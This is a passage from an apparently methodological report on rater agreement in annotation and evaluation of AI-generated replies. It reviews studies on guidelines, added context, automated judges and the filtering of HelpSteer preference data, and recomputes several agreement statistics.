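The effect of examples is harder to judge. Röttger and colleagues say that good guidelines combine instructions with explanations and illustrative examples, but they tested these together. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a procedure that could separate the effect of examples from that of the rules. Crowd workers read the draft instructions and look for cases that the wording doesn't settle. The person running the task labels some of these cases, which become examples in the instructions. If half of a new set of raters then got the rules alone and half got the rules with the examples, any difference in agreement would be due to the examples.

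When instructions are more detailed, raters can also ignore more of them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave 12 guidelines to four people classifying news sentences as subjective or objective. One pair, who chose labels in the usual way, reported relying less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on. They consulted the guidelines mostly for difficult sentences.

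The other pair had to name the guideline that applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their choices into labels. On two batches of 100 sentences, this pair's alpha was 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels, but only 0.29 and 0.39 for the guidelines. The two raters often chose different guidelines that led to the same label. With only two pairs of people, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that raters can agree on labels without reading the rules in the same way. For example, two raters may both mark a chatbot's reply as a policy violation, one for dangerous advice and the other for a rude tone, and a developer who wants to fix the model would need to know the reason for the label.

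### Asking about facts or asking for a verdict

Even with fixed criteria, the form of the question can change the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others were not shown the rule and said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Twenty people judged each of 2,000 items in each condition.

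The people who reported features produced more violation labels in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals whose feature-based labels were divided.

Part of the gap could arise because a single doubtful "yes" on any of three features counts as a violation. People may also be more lenient when they know their answer amounts to an accusation. Telling the people who labelled features what the judgement was for, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", did not close the gap.

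Researchers refining a rubric often replace one broad question with a checklist. This experiment suggests they should compare how many violations raters find with each version, as well as how well raters agree. A checklist could raise agreement but also make a model look worse than if raters judged its replies directly against the policy.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated each rater's uncertainty from disagreement between raters. Much as Guerdan and colleagues later recommended, they asked each rater for every acceptable score, given as a range. An item's ambiguity is the average width of these ranges. Its disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, compared with the overlap expected if ranges of that width were placed at random.

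Suppose two raters use a scale from 0 to 1, and the first accepts values from 0.2 to 0.4 while the second accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Ambiguity is the average width of the two ranges, 0.3. Half of the first range lies inside the second, compared with 40% expected by chance, and a quarter of the second lies inside the first, compared with 20%. These excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, and disagreement is the negative of their average, −0.075. If the second rater accepted 0.6 to 1.0 instead, the ranges would not overlap, so disagreement would rise to 0.3, while ambiguity would still be 0.3.

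Chen and Zhang used 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. They recruited 150 workers, with a different 25 for each task under each of three conditions:

- The baseline group saw only the item and the basic instructions.
- The context group also saw the comment that someone was replying to, or a sentence using each word.
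- The guidelines group saw five or six extra rules, which other workers had proposed after discussing items they disagreed on.

On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. The raters had not taken part in the discussions, so they knew the guidelines only from the written text.

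These effects rest on very few items, because a tenth of 50 is five. Items selected for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, even if nothing has changed. A second baseline group would have shown how much of the improvement was due to this tendency. The results offer a partial check, because new workers rated the same items under both interventions and only the matching one produced a significant reduction.

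The guidelines had no significant effect on either measure when applied to every item. They were much less detailed than the criteria that Röttger and colleagues used. One rule was that "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", which leaves raters to disagree about what is "condescending" instead of what is "toxic". The guidelines made people less certain about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by alerting them to kinds of similarity they had not considered.

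Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. Context could still plausibly increase disagreement by revealing differences in raters' standards that uncertainty had hidden. For example, a rater who can't see the message before "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." might accept any rating from harmless to fairly toxic. Raters who see that message can each settle on a narrow range, but their ranges may differ.

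### Disagreements that discussion did not settle

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when raters try to resolve their disagreements through discussion. The 316 crowd workers did one of two tasks. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, with an official definition on the screen.

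The workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, and the groups discussed the item in a text chat over two rounds. Afterwards each worker privately chose a label or the option "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm than about the place task, averaging 0.85 and 0.61 on a measure that is 0 for unanimity and 1 for an even split. But groups were not significantly less likely to resolve a disagreement about sarcasm than one about the place task. Why the workers thought they disagreed mattered more to whether they resolved it.

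The researchers modelled whether 308 discussions ended in agreement. The coefficient for calling a case subjective was −2.16, so a group with an even chance of agreeing if no member called the case subjective would have about a 10% chance if every member did. The chance would be about 19% if every member instead blamed a fuzzy definition (−1.45) or contradictory evidence in the text (−1.48).

The workers gave these reasons after the discussion, along with their final labels. Some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it, so the coefficients can't show that subjectivity caused the failure.

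"Irresolvable" also means only that a particular group could not settle a case by talking. Crowd workers can't decide what "sarcastic" will mean for a project, and some complained that they had no instructions on what counted. Workers on the place task said they settled disputes by going back to the definition. A group may therefore fail to settle a case because of a fuzzy definition that the codebook's author could easily fix.

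Discussion helped workers more than a second look alone. Smaller groups of workers, assigned at random, reconsidered their labels without discussion, either with or without seeing how others had voted. On the 25 place sentences with known answers, only the workers who talked became significantly more accurate. Groups split two to one adopted the majority's label only about half the time. It is probably easier to hold out in an anonymous chat than it was for the student coding alongside a professor in Campbell and colleagues' project.

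### Medical answers written by language models

No published experiment appears to have repeated Röttger and colleagues' three-group design on AI-written replies. The closest recent study, *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), varied what raters judged but not how detailed their instructions were. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written two-thirds of the answers, and doctors had written the rest. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. In a randomised design, they rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with a detailed codebook for each format.

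| Criterion | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The two figures for single sentences come from different ways of scoring the sentences. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With three labels, chance agreement is a third, so a kappa of 0.90 corresponds to 93% agreement and 0.74 to 83%. Fleiss' kappa could be much lower for the same ratings if nearly all the sentences were correct.

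The opposite changes in agreement on correctness and relevance are more informative than the levels of agreement. A physician can check a sentence about a drug's dose against medical knowledge without considering the rest of the answer. Relevance depends more on the whole answer. A sentence about drinking enough water may be padding in one reply and a necessary step in another, and physicians who agree that a reply addresses the question can differ over what that sentence contributes. Risk is difficult to rate in both formats because the failure is usually an omission, which cannot be found in any single sentence.

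## Experiments that give raters of AI replies more context

Malaviya and colleagues, who used the coffee question to argue for context, gave raters facts about the user and measured whether the raters then agreed more. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study received no new information about the patients.

### Building an imaginary user

Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from datasets used to test chatbots. Three language models labelled each query as needing more context or not, and all three labelled 1,881 as needing it. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. Someone who wants a five-day Swiss itinerary, for example, might have an economy, mid-range or luxury budget. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the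 answers described a consistent user. People who checked a sample rated about 76% of the questions as important.

Raters saw replies from two models and chose the better one or declared a tie. In the baseline setting, neither the models nor the raters had any context. In the second setting, only the raters saw the context, which consisted of follow-up questions and answers. In the third, the models also saw it before replying. Each setting had 100 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and three people judged each comparison, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five automated judges also rated each pair of replies.

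| Models compared | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Automated judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Automated judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
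| | Automated judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement between people rose by 3 to 9 points, but the rise was statistically significant for only one pair of models, Claude and Llama, and only when the models had the context too. Agreement between automated judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant. The automated judges rated many more comparisons, so smaller increases could be significant.

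Giving context only to the raters is the cleaner test of how context affects their judgments, because the models still reply without it. When the models also have the context, one reply may follow the user's wishes and the other may not, which makes the raters' choice easier.

### What guessing would score

These percentages are less impressive when compared with what guessing would score. For each comparison, Malaviya and colleagues found the most common verdict and calculated the share of ratings that matched it. If two people prefer Claude and one prefers Llama, agreement is 67%. If one chooses Claude, one chooses Llama and one calls a tie, agreement is still 33%.

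Suppose three raters guess, with equal probability, between two options. They all match a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three match:

1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 67% = 75%

If a tie is an equally likely third option, all three match one time in nine, exactly two match six times in nine, and all differ two times in nine:

1/9 × 100% + 6/9 × 67% + 2/9 × 33% = 63%

The human figures, from 66% to 76%, are therefore close to chance. The 63% baseline seems to fit them better, because they all correspond to whole numbers of ratings out of 300, as they would if every rating counted. According to the paper's caption, though, they exclude ties. Chance agreement is probably somewhat above 63%, because ties were less common than the other two verdicts.

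The published win rates for Claude and Llama without context are consistent with a majority verdict on 80 comparisons and three different answers from the three raters on the other 20. For agreement to be 66%, the raters must then have been unanimous on 18 comparisons and split two to one on 62.

| Claude and Llama | Unanimous | Two to one | All different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing among three options | 11 | 67 | 22 |
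| No context | 18 | 62 | 20 |
| Context for raters only | 29 | 56 | 15 |
| Context for models and raters | 34 | 56 | 10 |

Context probably did help, but the largest gain started from agreement little better than chance. Calculating Fleiss' kappa exactly would require knowing how often raters used each verdict. With three options, though, chance agreement between pairs of raters is at least a third, so kappa was at most 0.08 without context and at most 0.29 when both models and raters had context. By the same calculation, kappa was at most 0.33 in all nine human results, far below content analysts' minimum of 0.67.

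Agreement among five automated judges was 64% to 73% without context and 75% to 81% with it. They would reach 69% by guessing evenly between two options. Part of the increase may come from extra chance matches, because ties fell from 6–8% of majority verdicts to under 1%.

Malaviya and colleagues also calculated human agreement for comparisons in which one reply met more of the user's stated wishes than the other. Agreement was 77% to 83%, which they report as a gain of 9 to 15 points over the baseline. But the baseline row in their table, though labelled as human, repeats the automated judges' figures. Against the actual human baseline, the gains would be 11 to 13 points. This comparison is still uneven, because the baseline includes all the close calls, while the subset contains only pairs in which the replies met different numbers of wishes.

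### Which model wins, and why

When the models and the raters both had the context, raters reversed their ranking of two of the three model pairs. GPT-4o had trailed Gemini by 40% to 49% but now led by 53% to 33%, and Gemma overtook Jamba. Some or all of this change may come from differences in the replies, since the models also had the context when writing them.

When the raters had the context but the models did not, human raters preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. The automated judges reversed all three rankings, though one pair had been nearly tied. The evidence that giving raters context can change which model wins, even when the replies stay the same, therefore comes from the automated judges.

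Human raters chose ties more often in five of the six settings with context. For Claude and Llama, ties rose from 4% of majority verdicts to 18% and then 20%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both replies satisfy the user's wishes. That would be a sensible use of context, but it also means agreement can rise because more raters agree that the replies are equally good.

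The raters also explained their choices. With context, the share of explanations based on surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more explanations concerned content. For the automated judges, the instructions could have caused this shift, because the prompt with context asked them to explain which parts of the context the better reply had used, while the prompt without context asked only for a brief justification.

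### A user and a checklist

Raters who saw the context also had to do more than the baseline group. Before choosing a reply, they marked whether each reply satisfied each follow-up answer. With nine answers and two replies, that is 18 checks. The baseline group gave an overall preference without these checks.

Adding context changed the automated judges' task in a similar way, from saying which reply was better to checking each answer and choosing the reply that incorporated more of the constraints and answered the query most fully. The prompt for writing the follow-up questions had asked for ones that would be easy to check.

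The raters received a checklist of criteria as well as facts about the user. Raters who know that the user has hypertension could still disagree over whether clarity matters more than covering every answer, but they will probably choose the same reply if they have just counted the ticks on each reply's checklist. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain in agreement came from knowing about the user and how much came from the checklist.

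Other studies suggest that people can agree fairly well on checklist items without knowing the user. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), raters saw a query, two replies and a checklist written for the task, but not the persona that one of the replies was meant to suit. Kappa for individual checklist items was 0.62. In *CI-Work* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent's output had used particular sensitive information, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. But judging whether a reply mentions a budget is easier than judging which of two itineraries is better, and neither figure comes with a comparison group that had no list.

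Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning raters to four groups, who all judge the same replies and answer the same final question, "Which reply would be more useful to the person who asked?"

| Group | Description of the user | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | A paragraph saying, for example, that the user has hypertension | None |
| 3 | None | General items, such as "Does the reply say who should limit coffee?" |
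| 4 | The same paragraph | The same items |

A fifth group could read an equally long but irrelevant description, in case raters pay more attention simply because they have more to read.

Even this design wouldn't show that the raters were right about the user, because Malaviya and colleagues invented the users. Researchers could check by recruiting people who match the descriptions and asking which reply helped them more.

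A long list of facts also leaves raters to decide which ones matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts from users' earlier conversations were relevant to new prompts. They rated the facts relevant about 20% of the time, while automated judges did so 40 to 60% of the time. If automated judges reward a reply for using facts that people would ignore, a checklist will influence their verdicts more than people's. This could help explain why only the automated judges changed which models they preferred when the replies stayed the same.

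### More conversation, less agreement

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested a simpler kind of context, the earlier part of a conversation. They used 40 conversations in which one person was looking for a film and another person, playing the part of a recommendation system, recommended some. In each condition, three crowd workers judged whether each reply was relevant to the request and how useful it was to the user.

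| Context shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request or stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

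Agreement on relevance rose steadily as workers saw more of the conversation. If a user asks for "something similar", a worker needs to know which film the user mentioned before. Without the earlier conversation, workers tended to call replies relevant, apparently because they had no evidence to the contrary.

Agreement on usefulness fell from 0.68 to 0.56 when workers saw the whole conversation instead of part of it. For this question they also saw what the user said next, which sometimes conflicted with what had come before. For example, a user might have already seen a film but say they would watch it when it was recommended. One worker may trust the user's reaction and call the recommendation useful, while another calls it useless because it offers nothing new. Workers need a criterion for which evidence takes precedence, since more facts can't settle this disagreement.

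Workers agreed more on both questions when they saw the user's opening request than when they saw the whole conversation. They agreed less when they saw GPT-4's description of the user's need than when they saw no earlier conversation. Some workers complained that GPT-4's summaries left out the user's emotions, and Siro and colleagues suspect that inaccuracies in the generated text also reduced agreement.

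With 40 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Comparing labels for the same replies across conditions shows a larger effect. Usefulness labels given with no earlier conversation matched those given with all of it only about 15% of the time, whereas random labelling on a three-point scale would give 33% if each label were equally common. The workers agreed reasonably well within each condition, but their labels differed greatly depending on what they had seen, which a kappa from one condition cannot show.

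### Context that changes safety judgements

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave people potentially harmful queries together with a description of the situation. A question about picking locks, for instance, could come from a trainee locksmith or from someone planning a burglary. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the study used 450 queries, each with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 raters for each combination of query and context.

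Context had a large, statistically significant effect on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that raters need to know the context, but it doesn't show that they agree more when they do. For example, if 30% of raters consider a reply acceptable in one context and 70% do in another, the majority verdict changes, but two randomly chosen raters will agree 58% of the time in both contexts (0.3² + 0.7²).

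Missing facts can also make ratings too favourable. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated identical replies as safer than evaluators who did. Siro's workers were similarly generous when they lacked the conversation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes the method, in which an automated judge scored replies from 1 to 7 for a generic user and for a user with a particular profile. The judge was not formally validated against human ratings. According to the paper, financial advisers or clinicians would need extensive training and calibration to reach acceptable agreement on such a task, which suggests that the researchers did not expect a profile alone to produce that agreement.

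### Agreement when everyone knows the purpose

Raters can disagree about an output's quality even when they know what it is for. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine people rate AI-generated images for use on a T-shirt, in a presentation or as a phone background. They compared each person's scores with the average score from the others who rated the same images for the same use. On their version of Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was 0.45 for T-shirts, 0.44 for presentations and 0.35 for phone backgrounds.

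Every group was told the intended use, so agreement might have been even lower with no context. But the low figures would be expected if knowing the use settles some practical questions without settling differences in taste. Raters may all know that a hedgehog picture is for a phone and still disagree about whether they would want to look at it every day.

Raters agreed much better in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where six graduate students compared answers to coding problems on behalf of a beginner or an advanced programmer. Kappa was 0.80 on 24 comparisons with standard prompts. This is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose comparisons that were easier to judge and on which at least two automated judges agreed. Agreement was lower on eight comparisons where the prompt had been rewritten to suit the user. Those answers were longer and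 harder to judge, and the researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few comparisons.

### Facts and definitions tested separately

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating context from criteria in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, though they tested only automated judges. They had 13 models classify requests as safe or unsafe, changing either the facts or the safety definition while keeping the other fixed.

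The facts explained unfamiliar words or events. They raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024. They did not consistently help on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

Changing the definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" affected judges' answers less than it should have. Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, judges changed about 5% of their answers under these definitions, although following them would have required changing more than 15%. Removing the original definition left accuracy almost the same.

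The judges may understand the new definitions better than these results suggest. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2, the judges changed their answers more than twice as often. The familiar words seem to have led the judges to apply a standard learned in training, much as category names did in Halterman and Keith's tests. Judges that responded strongly to new facts were not consistently the ones that responded to new definitions, which is another reason to test the two separately.

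Alloula and colleagues measured whether judges matched the human labels, not whether they matched each other. But if a definition barely affects the answers, judges who agree after reading it may do so because of their shared training. Examples may guide judges better than definitions do. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that automated judges agreed more about privacy violations after they saw how people had labelled reference replies. Such examples supply criteria without stating them, and when they include labels for the reply being judged, a judge can copy the answer.

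### Knowledge that divides automated judges

Better-informed judges can also agree less. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score pieces of writing. The judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China, and none noticed that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

The researchers then had each judge write down its knowledge of the task and its possible biases, and create a rubric before scoring. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the ban and inconsistent figures, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed much less, although two of the three scores had become more sensible.

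Across 100 writing tasks, the average correlation between judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by another. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed earlier largely because they attended to the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. The pitch supports that interpretation, but the procedure also let judges develop different criteria. When they wrote their rubrics entirely independently, the correlation was about 0.24. In another condition, the judges received the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), with no facts about the task or definition of good writing, and each still wrote its own scoring rules. The shared headings restored 62% of total agreement.

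## Preference labels: which reply is better

Developers collect preference labels mainly to train chatbots. A rater reads a prompt and two replies, then chooses the better one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters seven options when building *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Raters could mark either reply as slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie so that raters would look closely at small differences.

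The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Under the common Bradley-Terry method, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

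If three of five raters prefer reply A and training uses all five labels, the best-fitting gap in score between the two replies is about 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. Many developers keep only the majority choice, and then this pair looks the same as one on which all five raters chose A.

A program can often check answers in mathematics or competitive programming, so developers need fewer human judgements there. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a story's creativity, pace and plot as examples of qualities that are hard to verify.

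### Telling people what to prefer

Content analysts write rules so that coders apply the researcher's category. A preference, however, is the rater's own, so a rule about what to prefer changes what the labels measure. Suppose that, for some question, 60 of 100 users prefer a long reply and 40 prefer a short one. If the developer tells raters to choose the shorter of two correct replies, the labels will show almost unanimous agreement on the reply that most users like less.

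Researchers who used a bad definition of television violence could still have discovered the error by asking viewers. With preferences, the outside check on a rule is the answers raters would have given without it, and the rule has replaced those answers. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the developer has turned a descriptive task into a prescriptive one.

This objection applies only if the developer wants to know what people like, and many "preference" tasks are meant to measure something else. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia told raters to penalise replies in the wrong language and to assess whether code had enough comments and followed established style. It encouraged them to check facts on the internet and required a relevant degree for science questions. Raters don't need a degree or internet access to say which reply they like. These raters were judging quality by Nvidia's standard,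 and one who ignored the rule about comments was making a mistake. A codebook is therefore as appropriate for this task as for coding newspaper articles.

One label can also mix a standard with the rater's taste. If the standard calls for enough comments and both programs have them, the rater must choose between the programs on other grounds, which may be a matter of taste. A developer who wants to separate the two can ask whether each reply meets the standard and, in a second question, which reply the rater would rather have received.

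### Agreement under general instructions

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement among raters who had almost no rules. They took 720 prompts, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Each prompt had two replies. Thirty-three computer science students scored each reply for quality from 1 to 5. At a different time, they compared the same pairs, choosing the better reply, or neither, and saying how much better it was. The students had an hour of training, but Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to allow personal interpretations.

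Two students judged each item. Their weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. These results do not support the assumption, often made by developers, that comparing replies is more reliable than scoring them.

The students were at least three points apart on about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. These gaps occurred on mostly different items in the two tasks, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

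That conclusion needs a comparison with the same task done twice, but nobody repeated a task. With two raters per item, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, so repeating the scoring task might have produced a similarly low overlap. Individual students were also not very consistent. When a student's two scores implied a preference, it matched that student's direct choice with a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.40 between two different students' direct choices. Some of the disagreement between students may therefore come from each student's own inconsistency rather than from different tastes or different readings of "quality".

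The study gives a baseline for codebook refinement but doesn't test refinement itself. All the students had the same general instructions, so the results can't show how much detailed instructions would have increased their agreement.

### What raised agreement in HelpSteer

Nvidia's datasets seem to complete the comparison, because their raters had detailed guidelines and their published agreement is high. But agreement can't be measured for the first one, *HelpSteer* (2023), because only one person rated each reply. About 200 raters scored replies on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. They had written definitions of each attribute, criteria for every rating level and a training course that ended with a test on 35 replies.

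Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept most of these guidelines, recruited about 1,000 raters and had at least three of them score each reply. In the initial collection, weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465, about the same as for the students who had no definition of quality. The comparison is loose because the raters and replies were different, but defining every level of the scale did not guarantee high agreement.

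Kappa then rose to 0.706. Between the two measurements, Nvidia and its contractor refined the codebook by clarifying how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But they also removed raters who often disagreed with others, had people review every rating at least twice, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely where a reply had up to five. Finally, they removed the roughly 10% of items on which raters still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings they collected.

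The companion dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, shows how selecting data can affect agreement when the rules stay the same. Its raters compared the same replies in the same project, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues calculated kappa before and after they removed data.

| Labels | All ratings | After selection | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, scores | 0.48 | 0.70 | Removed the 10% of items with the largest gaps |
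| Dsouza and Kovatchev, comparisons | 0.43 | 0.72 | Removed the 13% of items with the largest gaps |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | Clarified guidelines; removed raters, ratings and 10% of items |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | 0.489 | 0.878 | Kept the three most similar ratings; removed 10% of items, then those with an average near zero |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, selection alone raised kappa by 0.35, to 0.843, before the last step. That is more than the total rise of 0.33 in HelpSteer2. The clarified guidelines may also have helped, but the published figures can be explained without them.

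Keeping only the most similar ratings can greatly raise agreement, even when raters choose at random. If five raters toss coins to choose between two replies, at least three of the coins must match, so the three most similar ratings will always agree. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2 on Nvidia's scale, where negative numbers favour the first reply. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset shows a clear preference for the second reply and omits the two raters who preferred the first, one of them strongly.

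HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 items, more than 6,400 raters and a weighted kappa of 0.890 after the same kind of selection. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters, and the filtering of outlying ratings and divided items, but do not credit the guidelines. They removed items with large disagreements partly because these suggested that the task was "overly subjective", so 0.890 measures agreement on the items left after many matters of taste were removed.

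They also noticed that one contractor's raters mostly gave firm verdicts and another's mostly gave hedged ones. They suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more decisively, though easier prompts might explain the difference. Bernts and Hak found the same kind of unwritten rule in their transcripts of coder training.

Selection can still make sense for training, because a pair that splits raters gives a reward model little information about which reply to score higher. The HelpSteer2 data also produced much better reward models than several older datasets did. But the high kappa isn't evidence that people agree about helpfulness, or that the guidelines made them agree.

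### Agreement in 2026

Recent studies that keep most of their ratings still report modest agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348), perhaps because experts can check more of a legal report against facts.

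In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. Alpha was 0.47 after the researchers left out the person who agreed least with the others.

A much higher figure comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students scored 25 chatbot replies for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity, with an intraclass correlation of 0.899. But this is the reliability of the average of all 12 scores. The reliability of one student's score follows from it:

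0.899 / (12 − 11 × 0.899) = 0.43

As with the crowds that read political texts for Benoit and colleagues, a reliable average is no sign that individual raters agree.

Ties cause much of the disagreement. In 63% of the disagreements in Casu and colleagues' study, one rater declared a tie and the other chose a reply. When both chose a reply, their kappa averaged 0.68.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found nearly the same pattern. They asked experts to rank research reports by their own preference, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. The paper reports 82.9% agreement with half credit when only one expert declares a tie. Half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so 82.9% must reflect full credit. In that case, one expert declared a tie and the other chose a report on about 28% of pairs, and the two made opposite choices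 on only 17%, so ties account for 62% of the disagreements.

A tie option brings back the kind of threshold that Kennedy found in "tall". Two raters may see the same small advantage in reply A but disagree about whether it is big enough to count. A codebook could address this without telling raters what to like, for instance by reserving ties for pairs where the rater would be equally happy with either reply. The gain in agreement might be small, though. The pairs on which both raters chose a reply were probably easier, and the experts who compared 5,651 pairs reached only 0.428 even though their results are consistent with having had no tie option.

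The remaining disagreements seem to come partly from experts weighting qualities differently. Hwang and colleagues also had experts judge separate qualities of each report. One expert's overall rankings most closely followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims.

Agreement also rose when Hwang and colleagues looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. Agreement may therefore fall as a developer's models become more alike, even if the raters and codebook stay the same.

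### Which causes a codebook could remove

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why raters disagree. They used the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of replies, and HelpSteer2, including the ratings and items that Nvidia had filtered out. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies, unless every rater had only a slight preference or saw a tie. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

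They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A pair could have several causes, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The last column is this report's addition and applies the distinction between facts, criteria and taste.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What might settle it |
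|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Finding out what the user meant |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% | A rule, or knowing how much detail the user wants |
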